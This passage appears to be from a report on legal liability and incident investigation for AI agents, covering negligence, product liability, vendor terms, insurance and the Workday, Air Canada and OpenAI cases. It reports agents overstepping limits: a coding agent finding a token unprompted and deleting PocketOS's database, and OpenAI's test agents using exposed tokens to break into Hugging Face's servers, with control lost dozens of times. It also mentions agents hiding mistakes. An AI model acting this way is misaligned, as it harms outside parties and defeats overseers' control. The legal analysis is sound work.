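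Air accident investigators also separate learning from blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, they investigate only to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, which courts can still do. A similar body for AI could question OpenAI's on-call staff and publish their reasons without their names, while OpenAI remained answerable to Hugging Face.

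Some of the accident-investigation model would transfer badly to AI agents. Agent incidents are probably far too numerous to investigate individually, so the trigger for an investigation would matter a great deal. A threshold of a death or a billion-dollar loss would exclude the Hugging Face break-in. A sensible trigger might be an agent's unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, with a short initial inquiry to decide which cases need a full investigation. Aircraft investigations often take a year or longer, and by then a hosted model may have been retired, so the investigating body would need the power to order model weights and transcripts preserved from the first day.

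It would also need money for computing and access to models from several developers, so that it didn't have to rely on a developer involved in the incident. Even with legal access, investigators won't always be able to interpret an AI system's reasoning. At the hearing, Gallego, another senator, asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people can't clearly interpret. Liu reports that he answered "Minus 12 months" and described an OpenAI model whose reasoning was already partly unreadable.

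Developers could adopt some of these protections before Congress acts. A company could sign an agreement with an outside investigator now, letting the investigator choose the dates and questions, interview staff in confidence and publish the reason for every redaction. If the company waits until after an incident to negotiate, it will already know which questions it would rather avoid.

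## How liability is divided between developer, vendor and deployer

The day after PocketOS lost its database, Crane wrote that the company had contacted lawyers. PocketOS could not have sued the agent, because the law doesn't recognise an agent as a person that can own property, sign a contract or appear in court. The law does treat companies as persons, and they usually have some money to pay claims. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the EU never adopted the idea. Such a status would help an injured person only if someone had to fund each agent. Otherwise a company could give risky work to an agent with no assets, and victims who sued the agent would collect nothing.

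A claimant therefore needs a legal basis for holding a person or company liable. The main ones are contract, negligence, product liability, and rules that treat one party's acts as another's. What the claimant must prove depends on the basis, and the details vary by country.

### Blaming the agent in court

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It wrote that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, ruled out claims after travel. When Moffatt asked for the money, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

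In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Moffatt, the customer, won his claim for negligent misrepresentation by proving that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. He had kept a screenshot of the conversation. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

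The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it involved a chatbot that only gave advice. But a deployer whose agent issues a refund or deletes a file has even less reason to claim the agent is a separate party, since the deployer gave it the access it used.

California has barred a version of Air Canada's argument. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law removes a defence without creating a new right to sue, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, breach of contract or some other wrong. This makes the law firm Baker Botts's description of the ban, "narrow but targeted", seem more accurate than that of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill and calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail"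 in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

Defendants also keep most of their other arguments. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences. The final wording, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. So although a company can't argue that its agent acted on its own, it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. These arguments are similar, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them. Foreseeability has become a weak defence when a coding agent deletes data, because so many similar cases are now public.

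According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a narrower Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### Contracts and vendors' terms

A contract claim is often the simplest, because the claimant only has to prove what the other party promised, that it broke the promise, and what the breach cost. If PocketOS promised its customers access to their bookings, it makes little difference whether an employee or an agent deleted them. The contract's detailed terms usually cause the difficulty.

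In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's terms for business customers both limited the vendor's liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both excluded lost profits, and Anthropic's also excluded lost data. For individual users, OpenAI set the limit at 12 months' fees or $100, whichever was greater. A company that paid $200 a month under a 12-month cap could recover at most $2,400, even if an agent had cost it $100,000.

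The same terms included indemnities, which are promises to cover claims outsiders bring against the other party. Both vendors promised to defend business customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property. Neither made a similar general promise about data an agent deletes or systems it breaks into. A large customer may be able to negotiate one, but a small company that signs up online has little chance.

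Caps and disclaimers don't defeat every claim. California law doesn't let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, and British courts can strike out unreasonable limits in a business's standard terms. A vendor's marketing can also support a claim. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might destroy production environments. PocketOS could argue that it relied on this description and that it was false. Cursor could reply that it said the feature *can* stop such commands, not that it would stop all of them.

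Crane also notes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged "a critical bug" in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves. That would help show that Cursor knew its limits on agents sometimes failed, but much less so if PocketOS's agent wasn't running in that mode.

### Negligence

Someone who has no contract with the defendant can sue for negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Negligence suits agent incidents fairly well because the claimant can point to a precaution the defendant did not take, without explaining why the model acted as it did.

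A well-known American test for reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a company's agent has a 1 in 20,000 chance of wrongly deleting a database on each task, and the company runs 10,000 tasks a year. It should expect one wrongful deletion every two years on average. If each one costs $40,000, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, so spending $3,000 to remove the agent's power to delete databases is worthwhile.

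Proving causation is harder, because agents behave differently from run to run. In most civil cases the claimant must show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the loss. Suppose tests show that the agent deletes the wrong volume in 6% of runs without a warning label and 4% with one. The label would then have prevented about a third of the deletions, (6 − 4) ÷ 6, so the victim of any one deletion would probably lose. If the label instead cut the rate to 2%, it would have prevented two thirds, and the victim could win. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on rate testing. A company could be careless under Hand's test for leaving out the label and still not be liable for a particular deletion.

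Many courts also refuse to award damages in negligence for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or damage to property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses that lost customers because of a nearby gas leak could not recover their lost income in negligence. Courts make exceptions, especially where the parties have a special relationship, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The rule is still a serious obstacle for the rental firms that lost their bookings.

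### Product liability

Under product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, raises the question again. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists two product liability claims among the complaint's ten and calls them the most consequential. The case is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, but a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would also help people harmed by AI agents.

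The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover free and open-source software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity. A model built into another company's agent can count as a component, so a claimant may be able to sue both the agent vendor and the model developer.

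The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Proving this about an agent could be very hard for someone who has only the final message on a screen, and the directive helps in several ways:

- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include transcripts and test results.
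- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

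The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It might, for instance, produce a log showing that the user had typed the deletion command.

The directive compensates only natural persons, so a company can't claim. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not data used for professional purposes. If an agent wiped a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. Baude, the law professor whose lecture notes Claude deleted, couldn't claim for the notes even if he lived in France, because they were for work. PocketOS and the rental firms couldn't claim either. Nor could a traveller who had to pay for another car, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

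In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. A European company that loses data to an agent therefore has to rely mostly on its contracts and national law.

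### Attribution and agency law

Some rules treat a program's actions as those of whoever uses it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the deal. If the furniture shop's agent orders 40 lamps when the shop needs four, the shop will normally have to pay unless it can rely on a rule about mistakes.

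Legal rules about mistakes often depend on what someone knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on an exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that the seller must have known the price was a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, because the program did exactly what he had written it to do, and ruled for the seller. That reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, since no programmer chose its response to an absurd price. A court might look instead at what the deployer knew when it started the agent.

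Agency law concerns a person or company, here called a legal agent, that acts on behalf of another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so an AI agent isn't a legal agent, though the company that supplies it might be.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff argues that a software vendor can be liable for discrimination as an employer's agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring platform. According to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*, every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. US laws against job discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because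 Workday might be such an agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that she rejected the argument that Workday was also an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

To be a legal agent, Workday must have acted for the employers and under their control, with both sides' agreement. Control is the difficult part, because an employer can't inspect how the software ranks people. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, and that employers keep it because they can switch off features, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Taken alone, this argument would put almost any supplier under its customers' control, since customers can usually end their contracts. Chang also relies on how much Workday's software contributes to the decision. Lin had described the software as "participating in the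 decisionmaking process" and not merely applying the employers' criteria.

In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held a legal agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so Workday's liability doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable. This makes it harder for a vendor and its customer to defeat a claim by blaming each other.

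No court has yet found that Workday discriminated. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and in November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also argues that applicants report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak if the outcomes are only "rejected" or "no reply", because the software could have made rejection much more common without changing the kinds of reply people got. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

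*Mobley* would help few of the victims described here, because it depended on discrimination laws that explicitly mention agents. A rental firm suing over lost bookings has no such wording to rely on. The case is more relevant to vendors whose agents screen tenants, patients or borrowers, where other laws may apply to a company that makes decisions on a customer's behalf.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

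Hugging Face has the clearest claim against OpenAI, since it owned the servers that OpenAI's agents broke into. But an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued first, on 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED the group sued because Hugging Face wasn't taking action. LASST is seeking an injunction against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

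LASST has to show its own loss, and says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the intrusion. This argument has some precedent in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation could sue over staff time spent responding to a threat to its mission.

Proving knowledge may be a bigger obstacle. California's computer crime law applies to someone who accesses a system "knowingly and without permission". LASST cites AB 316, but that law only removes a defence. A claimant still has to prove that the defendant acted knowingly, and the agents' remarks that the attack was out of scope don't show what anyone at OpenAI knew. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST therefore also alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual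 knowledge or in willful blindness".

OpenAI's technical report contains some evidence for this. On 13 May, an agent searched Hugging Face with a login token that a Hugging Face user had exposed online. On 26 May, agents found six more such tokens and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack. Around the same time, though, one of its teams noticed that agents were getting onto the internet when they shouldn't. If anyone on that team also saw that agents were using the exposed tokens, LASST's case would be much stronger. If OpenAI learned this only in its later investigation, the tokens show only that it could have found out sooner.

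California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a different approach when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. This argument rests on people's decisions, not on what any agent knew. The state claims that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, broadly an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. It will have to show that testing inside one company endangered the public. Its case for this rests partly on OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

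OpenAI replied that the case "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support the factual part of that reply, but it is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable even though few tugs carried radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

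Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay penalties. Neither lawsuit would compensate Hugging Face.

### The possible claims over PocketOS

The table sets out the claims that the PocketOS deletion could support.

| Claimant | Defendant | Legal route | Evidence needed | Likely obstacle |
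|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller with no car | Rental firm | Contract | Booking confirmation; cost of another car | The sum is too small to be worth a lawsuit |
| Rental firm | PocketOS | Contract | What PocketOS promised; cost of the disruption | Limits in PocketOS's terms |
| Rental firm | Railway, Cursor or Anthropic | Negligence | A missing precaution that would have prevented the loss | The loss is purely economic |
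| PocketOS | Railway | Contract or negligence | Token screen, documentation, request log | Railway's terms; PocketOS's own mistakes |
| PocketOS | Cursor | Contract or misrepresentation | What Cursor promised; settings; transcript | Disclaimers and caps |
| PocketOS | Anthropic | Negligence or product liability | Tests showing an unusual rate of such deletions | Little access to evidence; economic loss |

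PocketOS's claim against Railway looks the strongest on the facts. Railway would struggle to argue that an agent's request was unforeseeable, because according to Crane it had promoted a service for connecting agents to its platform the day before. Railway also already had a safer design, a delayed deletion process that Abdelwahab had described online before the incident.

Railway could answer that its documentation warned customers that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", a line Crane himself quotes. It could also point to PocketOS's own mistakes with the token and the backups. In many places a court would then reduce the damages by PocketOS's share of the fault. Railway also recovered the data, so the remaining loss is the cost of the disruption. Crane expected it to take weeks just to match his customers' payment records with the restored accounts.

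The claim against Anthropic would need the most technical evidence. PocketOS would have to show that Claude Opus 4.6 deletes things in this situation more often than a reasonably safe model would, and that would require a substitution test with hundreds of runs.

PocketOS may owe its customers for the outage while its supplier contracts limit what it can recover. Any company that sells a service built on other companies' agents and servers faces the same risk, and should compare the liability cap in its customer contracts with the caps in its supplier contracts.

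### Insurance

Insurance might fill that gap, but some insurers have become less willing to cover AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving almost any use of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

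A small software company might not notice the difference, because standard general liability policies often don't count electronic data as property. It would claim under its cyber or professional liability policy instead. Cyber policies often pay for data lost through a security breach, but an insurer could argue that there was no breach if the company's own agent deleted the data with a valid token. Some policies also cover accidental deletion or system failure. A deployer should ask in writing, before an incident, whether that includes deletion by an agent.

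Start-ups have also begun selling insurance for AI. In 2025, Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. A policy that pays for a decline in performance might suit a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. But it might pay nothing if an agent that had always had a 1 in 20,000 chance of deleting a database finally did so, because the agent's performance would not have changed.

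Insurers also face the risk of many claims at once. If one model has a fault, thousands of deployers could suffer losses in the same week, whereas car accidents are mostly independent of each other.

### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

The argument for making developers pay is that only they can change the model's weights, and they see failures across all their customers, while each deployer sees only its own. Having to pay for the damage gives developers a reason to spend more on training and testing. They can also spread the cost by charging every customer slightly more, whereas bearing it alone could bankrupt a small company.

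Developers have a good argument against paying for every loss that involves their models. Anthropic didn't know that PocketOS had a powerful token in an unrelated file or that its only restorable backup was three months old. If developers paid for every such loss, careful customers would subsidise careless customers through higher prices, and careless customers would have less reason to change.

The argument for making deployers pay is that they choose the task, grant the permissions, keep the backups and benefit from the work. A company that hires out a digger doesn't normally pay when the customer digs through a gas pipe. The comparison is imperfect because the customer steers the digger, whereas Crane gave his agent a routine task in staging and it went looking for a token on its own. Deployers also can't guard against dangers nobody has told them about, and a small firm can't test a model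 thousands of times before using it.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), proposed putting the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 10,000 deployers like the one in the earlier example each expect to lose $20,000 a year, or $200 million in total. The developer could halve those losses by spending $50 million a year on better training, which would be worthwhile because it saves $100 million. But if each deployer spent $3,000 to remove the agent's power to delete databases, they would avoid nearly all of the losses for $30 million. The deployers can therefore prevent the harm more cheaply, and once they have done so, the extra training is no longer worth its cost for this one danger.

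The division of liability changes when the victim is an outsider. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI configured its tests, and OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so OpenAI is the obvious party to pay. The division also changes when the model itself is the source of the danger. If an agent hides its mistakes from its user, narrower permissions won't make it honest, and only the developer can retrain it.

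A sensible way to share the loss is to let an outsider claim the full amount from any company whose fault contributed, and have those companies then divide it among themselves. The EU's directive works roughly this way for the losses it covers. Suppose a court found that a rental firm had lost $10,000, and put half the fault on Railway, 30% on PocketOS and 10% each on Cursor and Anthropic. The firm could collect $10,000 from Railway, which would then recover $3,000 from PocketOS and $1,000 from each of the others. The rental firm wouldn't have to work out who had done what inside companies it didn't know. The drawback is that a rich company with a small share of the fault may have to pay the large share of a bankrupt one.

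Some harms could exceed what any company can pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, since nobody could collect after a catastrophe. He also suggests compulsory insurance. The Hugging Face intrusion might fit his proposal, but a court would have to estimate how likely a much worse outcome was, and experts disagree widely about such risks.

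### How the prospect of a lawsuit affects an investigation

In US federal courts, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. PocketOS reached that point when it contacted lawyers, if not earlier. Its own transcript, token settings and messages with Railway were evidence, and deleting them could have damaged its case. If a company loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced, a judge can order measures to repair the harm from the loss. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume the records were unfavourable, only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. It is less clear whether a company must also keep a retired model available for testing.

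Even preserved records can be hard to get. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* wanted data about people who had applied to Workday's customers. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday didn't have to provide it, because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. CDF Labor Law (2026) points to a term in Workday's contract that gives customers ownership of their content. Yet *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Workday now argues that there is no evidence its software ever scored most of the people in the case. Someone harmed by an agent could face the same problem when the vendor stores a transcript that belongs to the deployer.

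Beeler also let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, covered the results because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to advise the company. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts this with two cases in which courts refused privilege, one over 31 documents that a criminal defendant had produced with Claude and the other over a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs. The rulings depended on how far lawyers had directed the work.

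Privilege doesn't normally cover the underlying facts, so a transcript that a harness saved automatically doesn't become privileged when someone emails it to a lawyer. But a company could have its lawyers direct the reruns after an incident. If the agent repeated the mistake in 60 of 1,000 runs, the company might be able to withhold that figure from the victim, who may have no way to repeat the test. Beeler also held that Workday didn't waive privilege by saying publicly that it tested for bias. That is a reason to be wary when a company announces that it has tested a fix but doesn't publish the results.

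Having lawyers commission an investigation doesn't always keep the report confidential. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. The same reasoning could apply to an ordinary postmortem. Restricting a report to lawyers also prevents engineers from learning from it.

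The other side's lawyers will almost certainly read a published postmortem. Courts generally let a party use its opponent's own statements against it, and LASST's complaint draws heavily on the technical reports that OpenAI and METR published in August. Claimants look for statements like OpenAI's admission that early signals could have led to a faster response, or the Railway chief executive's first reply to Crane, that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Tom's Hardware read Railway's later blog post as appearing to admit some culpability.

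Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a claimant can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, though a court may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. So if Railway extended its 48-hour delay, PocketOS couldn't use the change to prove fault. But the rule wouldn't exclude evidence of the delay that the dashboard already had, and many courts don't apply it to the analysis in a postmortem.

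The agent's "confession" would carry less weight than a manager's email. PocketOS might get it admitted as a record of what the software produced, but Cursor's lawyers could call an expert to dispute its reliability. A rule proposed for US federal courts in 2025 would require some machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony.

Publishing as little as possible, as a company's lawyers may advise, also has risks. In his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and uses this as evidence that the public needs a court's protection. Under the new EU directive, courts presume that a company's product was defective if the company withholds evidence it has been ordered to disclose. A better approach is to publish the facts, which an opponent could probably obtain anyway, and to keep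 the lawyers' opinion on who was at fault in a separate document.
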